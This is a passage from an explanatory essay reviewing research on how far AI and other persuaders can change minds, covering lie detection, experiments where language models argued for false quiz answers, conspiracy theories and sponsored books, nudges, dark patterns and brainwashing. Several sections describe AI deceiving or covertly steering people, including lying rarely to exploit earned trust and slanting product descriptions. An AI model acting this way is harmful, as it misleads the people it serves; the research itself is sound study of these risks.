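The cheap-talk limit protects only listeners who think about what the persuader wants. *From People to Prompts*, by the marketing researcher Tomaino (2026), describes experiments that suggest people may be less wary of an AI for a reason unrelated to its honesty. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever opinion the participant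 first gave.

People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said it had no real opinions or its position was hard-coded. Tomaino suggests that arguing with something that can't change its mind seems pointless, and that people who don't argue miss the chance to remind themselves of their own reasons. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded or asked them to try to persuade it, and disappeared when participants read a message and couldn't reply.

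The theory recommends almost the opposite. If a persuader's position is fixed whatever the facts are, its opinion is not evidence, and a listener should rely only on reasons she can check. Whoever hard-coded the position may also have had a motive. But the participants heard arguments about exercise that they could assess for themselves, so they weren't necessarily wrong to be open to those arguments.

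Telling people that a machine wrote something doesn't seem to make them much warier either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information. Nearly everyone given the AI label believed it. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance, and by practically the same amount with the AI label as with no label.

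Older participants were an exception, and responded less to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written. The policies were also obscure, and few people had firm views on them. The messages relied on evidence and expert endorsements, which may persuade people regardless of who wrote the message. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that more personal messages might lose more of their effect if labeled as AI-written.

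Other studies disagree about the effect of labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when told that an AI had written them. However, people's opinion of an argument is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people knew what they were talking to. This fits the labelling experiment better than Tomaino's, even though people could argue back. Perhaps the persuader's identity matters less when the argument includes specific evidence.

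None of these experiments tests the cheap-talk limit directly, because "written by AI" doesn't tell the listener what the persuader wants. A better test would label the message, for example, "written by an AI that earns commission if you agree". The employers on Freelancer.com are the best evidence that people can discount a message by the right amount. They were spending their own money, many had hired before, and they could see how each job turned out. Someone chatting to an AI about politics usually has none of these advantages.

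The limit also applies only to claims that the listener has to take on trust. A mechanic can persuade a customer by showing her a worn brake pad, however greedy he is, and an AI can offer reasons and evidence that its listener can check. When listeners can't check a claim, knowing the persuader's interests is especially useful because it lets them discount what they hear without spotting individual lies, which people are bad at spotting.

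## How well people detect lies, and whether falsehood persuades as well as truth

People judging from a brief encounter whether a stranger is lying do little better than a coin toss. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged the honesty of 4,435 others. In a typical experiment, about forty people with no training or polygraph each judged sixteen messages lasting just under a minute, half of them lies. Across the experiments, people were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%. A few experiments found accuracy of around 70%, but these were mostly small, and Bond and DePaulo attributed the high scores to chance.

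The judges recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. This gap comes from truth bias, a tendency to believe what people say. The judges called about 57% of all messages true. Someone who randomly called 57% of messages true would be right about 57% of truths and 43% of lies, so the judges' skill added only four or five points to each figure.

Judges thought 47% of lies and 39% of truths were lies, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. An impression that someone is lying is therefore very weak evidence. It should raise a 10% probability that they are lying to about 12%.

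Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others whose jobs expose them to lies are no better at detecting them than other people. Bond and DePaulo found practically no difference in accuracy in studies that gave experts and non-experts the same messages. Experts may be more suspicious, but suspicious people disbelieve more truths as well as more lies.

Critics of these experiments say that the lies are trivial and that a liar with a lot to lose would give himself away. The evidence is mixed. When experimenters varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, observers found it somewhat easier to tell the more motivated speakers' lies from their truths, but comparisons between studies showed no such difference. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed also tended to look less honest when they were telling the truth.

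People everywhere think that liars avoid eye contact, according to Levine (2018). *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes a common view that false stereotypes like this one lead judges astray. A more discouraging explanation is that liars behave almost the same as people telling the truth. Researchers have examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that most were unrelated to lying and the rest were generally weak. If this explanation is correct, teaching people the right signs won't help much.

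Having no face may give an AI that communicates by text less of an advantage in lying than one would expect. Bond and DePaulo found that people who read a transcript detected lies about as well as people who watched a video with sound, and better than people who watched a silent video.

### How accuracy depends on the share of lies

The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls the gap between the two success rates the veracity effect, and credits the idea to Hee Sun Park, who was then a master's student. Because of this gap, overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements are lies:

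accuracy = share of truths × 61% + share of lies × 47%

The last column of the table gives the score of someone who simply believes everything.

| Share of statements that are lies | Correct when judging each statement | Correct when believing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 10% |

With these success rates, believing every statement gives more correct answers than judging each one, unless more than about 45% of statements are lies. If 10 statements in 100 are lies, people who judge each one will make about 40 accusations, about 35 of them against someone telling the truth. Truth bias is therefore sensible among mostly honest people, unless missing a lie is much worse than making a false accusation.

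Levine's truth-default theory goes further and holds that people usually don't judge whether a statement is true. They don't consider the question unless something makes them suspicious, as Levine (2026) explains in *Automated Trust*, and this leaves them open to misinformation. Experimenters prompt suspicion by asking whether a statement is true, so people probably catch fewer lies in everyday conversation than the 47% they catch in experiments.

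A deceptive AI could take advantage of this by lying very rarely. The AI that turned a politician against a longtime adviser had first earned his trust with accurate warnings, so he had little reason to start checking when it gave him a false one.

### Whether people have a better defence

A pessimistic reading of these results is that people are almost defenceless against a deceptive AI, which can lie fluently and without nervousness. Listeners would notice at best about half of its lies, even when looking for them.

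In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément, Mercier and colleagues (2010) accept that people are bad at spotting lies from behaviour, but argue that they protect themselves in other ways, by asking whether the source is competent and well-meaning and whether the content is believable. Someone might trust a friend's opinion of a Japanese print, for example, unless the friend is selling it. Sperber and colleagues therefore think it is more urgent to study how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation than to run more lie-detection experiments.

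They compare trust in conversation to walking through a crowd. People walk close to strangers without fear, but they casually monitor where everyone is going and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. Similarly, a listener can trust others most of the time because part of the mind is always checking.

This view contradicts that of the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people automatically believe what they hear and only afterwards reject some of it. In one of Gilbert's experiments, participants read supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants could infer nothing from learning that a monishna isn't a star, so they had no reason to remember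 it. The effect disappeared when other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as one about whether Patrick is a good father.

Vigilance starts early. Three-year-olds already prefer to learn from people who have been accurate before. There is also an evolutionary argument, which Sperber (2013) defends in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until it no longer paid to listen. On this view, people are mostly honest because others would catch them if they weren't. (Mercier applies similar reasoning to propaganda, which he thinks people mostly resist.)

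The evolutionary argument is less reassuring about AI. It depends on speakers suffering when they are caught lying, and someone running an AI from an anonymous account may not. Judging whether a claim is plausible also requires some knowledge of the subject, and an AI may know far more about it than the listener.

Bond and DePaulo offer some support for the vigilance view, noting that when people describe how they discovered a lie, they rarely mention the liar's behaviour. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else. Finding out this way is a real defence, but it can come too late to prevent harm, as when an accountant has already paid a thief.

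If the pessimists are right, a persuader should do about as well with falsehood as with truth, but if people are vigilant, falsehood should work less well, at least when listeners know something about the subject or have time to learn what the persuader is like.

### Honest and dishonest advice in a quiz

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either a person paid for succeeding or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader had to argue for the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the wrong answer to the others. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a human or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

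| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude was better than the paid humans at both helping and misleading. Whether its true or false arguments were more persuasive is less clear. The false ones lowered accuracy by 15 points and the true ones raised it by 12, but 70% of answers were right without any help, so there were many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. If Claude's arguments never backfired, they corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right.

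This apparent advantage for truth disappears when measured in odds. Claude roughly doubled the odds of whichever answer it argued for, true or false. So people seem to have given its false arguments about as much weight as its true ones, and to have been harder to mislead mainly because they often already knew the answer. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 was more worrying, because its true arguments multiplied the odds by about 1.7 and its false ones by about 2.2.

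The quiz takers learned to distrust a dishonest AI. Claude's success at promoting wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success with right answers didn't clearly change. Once a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60% of the time from then on, down from 73%. There was no such drop for human persuaders, perhaps because people are more forgiving of a person's mistakes, or because Claude had sounded so certain. Claude used words like "absolutely" and "completely" more than the humans did, which seems to explain a little of its initial advantage.

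This is the kind of vigilance that Sperber and colleagues describe, and it developed within a single quiz. But Claude was unusually easy to catch lying, since it did so about half the time on questions whose answers people often knew. People would find it much harder to learn to distrust a persuader that lied once in a hundred answers, and only on subjects they knew nothing about.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

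An earlier experiment had suggested that truth might have a natural advantage. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut that evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth, and the effect was just as strong two months later, according to The Decoder's *Tailored AI counter-evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds*. Rand later told The Wall Street Journal that conspiracy theories are especially vulnerable to evidence because most are so implausible.

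An AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when little evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about seven points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else, and it worked better than reading a list of the known facts. In the Trump case, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on facts and more on advising caution and asking what evidence would support the theory. This may have helped people see how little evidence they had.

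In all these experiments, the AI argued only against conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could promote them equally well. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The AI was allowed to invent evidence in all but one experiment. The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

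| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

With permission to lie, the models were about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so a well-informed listener should have become more doubtful on average. Participants instead tended to believe whichever side the AI happened to take. They also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting a theory, and came away trusting AI more than before. (Listeners seem to have missed inaccurate claims in the contests between AI and expert human persuaders, too.)

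The first experiment showed one sign of an advantage for truth. The AI moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. This may be partly because people started at 55 on average, which left them slightly more room to fall than to rise.

These results count against the idea that people can tell good evidence from invented evidence during a conversation. They count less against the vigilance view as a whole, because the study included only people whose belief was between 25 and 75. These participants already thought the theory might be true, so they would not reject it simply for being implausible. An AI might be much less persuasive to people who think the theory is absurd.

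### What happens when the AI may not lie

Telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by almost two thirds, but hardly affected its success at debunking them. One reason is that it now failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it while laying out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by about 14 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it was still about 64% as effective as it had been with permission to lie.

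So GPT-4o kept most of its power to mislead even when it wasn't allowed to invent evidence. In the fact-check, only 6% of its claims for the theories were false under the new instruction, compared with 23% before. It could still pick out suspicious facts and omit their context, much like the persuader who showed only the best of ten traffic counts. Even when GPT-4o was free to lie, the most accurate quarter of its conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, about the same as the average for all such conversations. A rule against false statements helps, but an AI can obey it and still mislead people, and a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time may find nothing wrong.

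OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly ignored instructions to promote conspiracy theories and argued against them instead, even without being told to stick to the truth, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three recent models largely complied, although they also had their developers' usual safeguards. So how well an AI can promote falsehoods depends partly on what its developer has trained it to refuse.

Corrections worked well too. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI might have lied to them, and a second AI corrected its false claims. This left belief about six points below where it had started. But the second AI was given a full transcript of the conversation and the first AI's instructions. Few people misled by a chatbot will get such a thorough correction.

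People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 points. When the AI argued for it, that share rose by less than nine points with any model, and the increases could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious when a false statement could damage their reputation. If this holds for real posts, an AI could make many people privately believe a false theory without persuading nearly as many to spread it.

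## How much influence comes from exploiting cognitive biases

The AIs that promoted conspiracy theories still had to give reasons, even if they invented some of them. A manipulator can also influence people without giving reasons, by exploiting cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgment and choice. For instance, people tend to keep whichever option is already ticked on a form and to overlook a charge that appears only on the last page. If such biases give a persuader a lot of control, the ceiling on manipulation is high. Researchers have tested this on millions of people, mostly in studies of nudges and dark patterns.

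A nudge influences people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or significantly changing their cost. Examples include a letter telling a household that it uses more electricity than its neighbours and a pension scheme that enrols employees unless they opt out. Many nudges aren't manipulative, because governments mostly use them to help people and a simple reminder may not exploit any bias. But a manipulator could use many of the same techniques.

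### What nudges achieve

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined results from more than 200 publications, covering about two million people, in *The effectiveness of nudging*. The average effect was d = 0.43 (0.45 before a correction), which is conventionally considered small to medium. They acknowledged the true figure was probably lower, because researchers tend to publish their successes, but still concluded that nudges work across many kinds of behaviour.

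*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that adjusts for unpublished failures, and the average effect fell to 0.04. Using only the most precise estimate from each study gave 0.11. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about attempts to change behaviour without financial rewards.

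Corrections like these rely on guesses about unpublished results. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) avoids much of this guesswork by using the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. In 126 trials on 23 million people, the nudges raised the share who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, from about 17%. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. Forecasters familiar with the subject typically expected 4 points from the nudge units, though professional nudge designers expected about 2.

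Much of the gap comes from the size of the trials. The typical group in an academic trial had 484 people, few enough for chance to move the result by two or three points. Suppose the true effect is 1.4 points. A trial of that size would find a statistically significant increase only if it measured an increase above about 4.4 points, which would happen about 9% of the time. Those trials would report an average increase of about 5.5 points, about four times the true effect, and readers would believe that figure if journals published nothing else. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials without a significant result had only about a one in ten chance of publication. The typical nudge-unit group had about 10,000 people, and the units kept a record of every result. The final version of *RCTs to scale* (2022) attributes about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest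 to differences between the nudges.

One such difference is that academics more often dealt with people in person, while the nudge units usually sent letters or emails. Many of these presumably went unread, so they couldn't exploit the recipients' biases. The 1.4 points may therefore partly reflect a practical bound.

Defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, are the main exception to all this. Mertens and colleagues found an average effect of 0.62 for defaults, larger than for any other technique. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also make an exception for defaults in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. The nudge units could rarely change defaults, and DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that did. Organ donor registration rates are nearly 60 percentage points higher in European countries that register people unless they object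 than in those where people have to sign up.

Information only influences people who read it, understand it and care about it, whereas a default also works on people who do none of these things. But setting a default is barely persuasion, because someone who has never thought about organ donation can end up on the register without any change in what they believe or want. Setting a default also requires control of the form, which an AI that can only talk doesn't have. An AI that does someone's shopping or fills in their paperwork does have this control, because its choices take effect unless the person steps in.

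### Dark patterns

Dark patterns are designs that confuse people, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into doing something, such as buying a service they don't need. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested some of them by offering Americans a dubious data protection plan. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which recommended accepting and hid refusal behind a button marked "other options". In the aggressive version, people who kept refusing also had to sit through several screens about identity theft, with a countdown before they could move on. Strahilevitz (2022) later presented the results to California's privacy regulator:

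| Version | Signed up | Signed up, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

The difference between the last two columns implies that roughly one in eight people who saw the aggressive version abandoned the experiment. Unlike the mild version, the aggressive one also annoyed people. A company that wants its customers to come back might therefore prefer the mild version, even though it produced only about half as many extra sign-ups.

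Even the mild version had about ten times the effect of the average government nudge. One reason is that everyone in the experiment saw the screen. Another is that dark patterns exploit inattention and dislike of effort, which matter most when a decision seems unimportant. Someone halfway through an online survey may click the highlighted button without reading it, or give in because refusing would take another minute. A tiresome refusal process lowers the confidence a person needs before agreeing, but it would work much less well on somebody who was sure the plan was a scam. Techniques like countdown timers also seem very unlikely to change anyone's religious beliefs.

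In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked particularly well. Loaded language and claims about what other people were buying worked less well. This is mildly reassuring about chatbots, which must rely mainly on language unless they also control the page.

### When an AI steers the choice

A chatbot that recommends products has some control over what people see. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading AI models.

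| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutrally described | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% | 18% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 41% | 10% |

(The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, with zero for participants who noticed no bias.)

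Putting the sponsored books first, a classic nudge, made little difference. The descriptions mattered far more. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to its descriptions of the other books or made them sound dull. It praised the sponsored books almost every time, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the praise helped. The chatbot rarely made things up. Slanting the descriptions looks more like controlling the evidence than exploiting a bias, because a reader who relies on the chatbot can't know that a book it describes in one flat sentence is very good.

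The labelled version comes close to testing whether people discount an AI they know has a commercial motive, and they hardly did. The label and warning reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by about six points, but that could be chance, and the two versions ran a few weeks apart. Perhaps people noticed the label but didn't connect it with the caveats about everything else.

The stakes were very low, though. After choosing, participants could swap their book for one dollar, and about two thirds did, although the books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. People the chatbot had steered were no more likely to swap than anyone else, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as a sign of conviction. A simpler explanation is that many participants would have been about equally happy with several of the books. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their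 book fell by about five percentage points among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

A perfectly rational listener is easy to move if she is nearly indifferent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 45% chance that she would enjoy the sponsored book more than the alternative, and will choose it at 50%. Under the p/t ceiling, a persuader could then persuade her up to 90% of the time. For the accountant with the suspicious invoice, the ceiling was about 1%. The 61% in this experiment is therefore compatible with a high ceiling on choosing novels and a very low one on handing money to strangers.

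There is some evidence of similar steering outside the laboratory. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) followed people's conversations with AI alongside their searches and browsing, and reports that a recommendation can move people towards a brand they had previously shown no interest in. The study did not assign recommendations at random, so some of these people may have been about to look for the brand anyway.

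Other experiments have tested whether telling an AI to use manipulative tactics makes it more persuasive. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some people discussed them with a neutral AI, others with an AI that had a hidden goal, and the rest with an AI that had a hidden goal and a set of established psychological tactics. In financial dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative AI, compared with about 30% with the neutral one (the paper gives both 28% and 36%). In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Adding the tactics made no clear difference, although a study this small could easily have missed a modest one.

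In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as getting someone to oppose a policy or prefer a riskier investment. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read one-sided information cards.

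On public policy, the manipulative version used such tactics in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% for the other version, yet it was no better at changing beliefs or getting people to sign petitions. Both generally did better than the cards. In finance, however, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, and in health it was the only one to reverse people's preferences more often than the cards did. Overall, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it persuaded.

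### Weak levers or a poor search

One reading of these results is that exploiting biases is a weak way to change anything people care about. Mertens and colleagues found the largest effects on food choices and the smallest on financial ones, and suggest that people rely less on mental shortcuts when a decision matters to them. According to the review article *Emotion Beyond Bias*, whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. The petition experiments fit this pattern, since most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

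Alternatively, some nudges may have large effects that the averages hide. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, complain that the nudge averages combine interventions as different as labelling a vegetarian meal "dish of the day" and giving diners 50% more pasta. They add that researchers may not bother to test the strongest nudges because the results are too obvious.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to the corrections that bring the average effect down to zero. These corrections assume that true effects are spread symmetrically. Because about 91% of the published estimates are positive, that assumption implies that many negative results are missing. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing and a few did a lot. Another method, which uses only the positive results and doesn't assume symmetry,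 puts their average at 0.37, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.60.

If the effects of nudges vary widely, a persuader who can search for the strongest ones would benefit greatly. Szaszi and colleagues point out that even if publication bias is severe, the data imply an average effect of 0.08, with 95% of effects within about one unit on either side. If that spread were real and bell-shaped, the best of a hundred nudges would have an effect of about 1.3, enough to put the average nudged person above 90% of the control group.

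The spread in effect sizes probably isn't all real. Publication bias can create some of it, and DellaVigna and Linos found limited variation among the nudge units' results. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08, comes from the pasta experiment. It is so large partly because many diners cleared their plates, which made the standard deviation used to calculate the effect size small. Measured by calories in the entire meal, the effect was about 0.8. The researcher who ran the experiment also doesn't consider it a nudge.

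A better argument against undiscovered techniques with strong effects, at least ones that work on almost everyone, is that strong effects are easy to detect. A trial with about 35 people in each group would clearly show the effect of a letter that raised sign-ups from 17% to 47%. Researchers have run hundreds of larger trials, and apart from defaults they have found few effects of that size that hold up. Companies have also had years to experiment on their own websites, with money at stake, and the dark patterns that work best still mostly hide things or obstruct people.

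This argument covers only the kinds of techniques that people have thought of trying, and it barely applies to techniques whose effects differ from person to person. An average effect of 1.4 percentage points could mean that a letter works on one person in seventy, and a different letter might work on someone else. An AI that knew which letter to send to whom could do far better than either letter alone, but it would have to learn this first. Detecting an effect of about one percentage point takes roughly 10,000 people per group, so testing a thousand letters would take around ten million people, and learning which letter suits which reader would take even more. A persuader without an audience that large would need to understand people well enough to predict what will work on them.

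## Brainwashing, hypnosis and state mind-control programmes

Governments have tried to change the minds of people who couldn't leave, while controlling whom they met, when they slept and whether they were safe. If persuaders with that much power can't make people believe whatever they like, it is harder to see how an AI could do it through a chat window that users can close.

Learning anything from these attempts requires separating belief from compliance, which is doing or saying what the persuader wants. A threat can make people comply without changing what they believe. For example, a prisoner who is certain of his innocence may still sign a confession if signing lets him sleep.

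### Thought reform and the Korean War prisoners

Edward Hunter, an American journalist who also worked in propaganda and intelligence, brought the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950. It translates a Chinese expression, and Hunter used it for what China's new Communist government was doing to its opponents, which the government called thought reform. During the Korean War, Americans began to fear that the Chinese were doing the same to captured soldiers, some of whom had publicly sided with the enemy.

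Few American prisoners changed sides for good. About 4,400 survived the Korean War, and 21 of them, roughly one in two hundred, refused to go home. Most of the 21 later left China. About two thirds of the Chinese prisoners held by the American-led forces refused to return to China, and nobody attributes this to a secret American technique. Many of those prisoners had fought against the Communists a few years earlier, and anti-Communist gangs in the camps terrorised others into refusing.

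The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners on their release in 1953 and found that the Chinese had obtained plenty of collaboration but had changed few political beliefs. Dozens of captured airmen had confessed to waging germ warfare, which the United States denied. Albert Biderman, a sociologist working for the US Air Force, attributed these confessions to familiar kinds of coercion. The airmen retracted them after their release, though they were again under pressure to say what the people around them wanted to hear.

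The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied the most intensive form of thought reform. For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he interviewed 25 Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese people who had fled the country. Nearly all the Westerners had made false confessions, and many were confused about what they believed when they got out, but Lifton judged that only one or two had really converted. The rest mostly drifted back towards their old views, although the experience troubled some for years.

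These interviews are weaker evidence of how well thought reform worked on the Chinese. Its most successful converts had no reason to flee, so Lifton would never have met them. They also went on living among people who professed the new beliefs, whereas the Westerners left China. One or two in 25 is therefore an estimate of how many conversions survive a complete change of surroundings. The share who believed while still inside may have been higher.

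### MKUltra

The CIA began looking for ways to control behaviour partly out of fear of Chinese and Soviet brainwashing. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) records testimony about the resulting programme from the agency's director, Stansfield Turner. MKUltra ran from 1953 to 1964 and funded research on behaviour control, often by researchers who didn't know where the money came from. Turner listed 149 subprojects. Fifty-six concerned drugs or alcohol, and at least six of those involved tests on people who didn't know they were taking part. Eight concerned hypnosis, and others covered lie detectors, conjuring tricks and extrasensory perception. This range doesn't suggest that the CIA had found a method that worked and was refining it.

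The CIA destroyed most of its MKUltra files in 1973, with the approval of its director, Richard Helms. Seven boxes survived because someone had filed them with old budget papers. They hold mainly approvals and receipts, with no general reports on how the research was going, so the lack of any recorded success is only weak evidence that the research failed.

There are better reasons to think that MKUltra failed. Senator Edward Kennedy told the hearing that the CIA had admitted the secret drug tests made little scientific sense. The agents monitoring the tests were not qualified observers, and they seldom saw their subjects after the first few hours. John Gittinger, a former CIA psychologist, testified that by about 1962 he was satisfied that brainwashing by drugs or other exotic means did not exist. The agency also let the project end in 1964, although smaller programmes followed, and it would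 presumably have made more use of a reliable way to control people if it had found one.

The programme did serious harm. In 1953, Frank Olson, a civilian working for the US Army, died in a fall from a hotel window about a week after the CIA gave him LSD without his knowledge.

MKUltra also helped fund Ewen Cameron, a psychiatrist in Montreal who hoped to erase the patterns of thought behind patients' illnesses and replace them with healthier ones. In a follow-up study published in 1967, about 60% of the most heavily treated patients still had memory gaps, covering six months to ten years before treatment. There is no good evidence that Cameron gave anyone lasting new beliefs. His results suggest that destroying what is in a mind is far easier than replacing it with something chosen, though his patients were already ill and so are an imperfect guide to other people.

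### What hypnosis adds

Some people respond to hypnosis much more than others. Researchers usually measure this with a test such as the Stanford Hypnotic Susceptibility Scale, in which a hypnotist makes a standard series of suggestions (twelve in one common version) and counts how many the person responds to. For example, the hypnotist might say that the person's eyes are glued shut, then challenge the person to open them. Most people score in the middle. Perhaps one in ten responds to nearly every suggestion, and a similar share to almost none.

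The psychiatrist Orne (1966) explains in *Hypnosis, motivation and compliance* that the hypnotizability scale is meant to measure changes in what people experience, so a high score doesn't mean that someone is obedient. Someone who keeps their eyes shut to please the hypnotist has failed the test, even if the hypnotist can't tell. Orne looked for signs that easily hypnotized people were also more compliant, and found none. When the laboratory asked people to post it a card every day, those who were easily hypnotized sent no more cards than the rest. They also tended to arrive later for appointments and to accept weaker electric shocks. Telling people under hypnosis to do something after waking tended to work less well than simply asking them.

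Older experiments seemed to show that hypnosis could make people endanger themselves and others. In 1939, Rowland reported that three of four hypnotized people reached for a live rattlesnake, while 41 of 42 people who weren't hypnotized wouldn't go near it. Rowland also reported that two other hypnotized people threw what they had been told was dangerous acid at an assistant.

Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, repeated this kind of experiment at the University of Sydney with a better control group. Six students were deeply hypnotized. Six others, who had not responded to hypnosis, were told to fool the hypnotist by pretending to be hypnotized. The hypnotist didn't know which students were pretending, so he put the same pressure on both groups. He asked each student to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of concentrated nitric acid with a bare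 hand, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. Hidden glass protected the students from the snake, and the experimenters secretly swapped the acid for coloured liquid before anyone threw it. Three other groups were awake and didn't pretend to be hypnotized. The table leaves out one of these groups because the experimenters mistakenly treated some of its members quite differently from others.

| Six students in each group | Reached for the snake | Took the coin | Threw the "acid" |
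|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotized | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pretending to be hypnotized | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Awake, with an experimenter who expected them to comply | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Awake, with an experimenter who expected them to refuse | 3 | 1 | 1 |

(The sixth hypnotized student was too upset by a harmless lizard to continue.)

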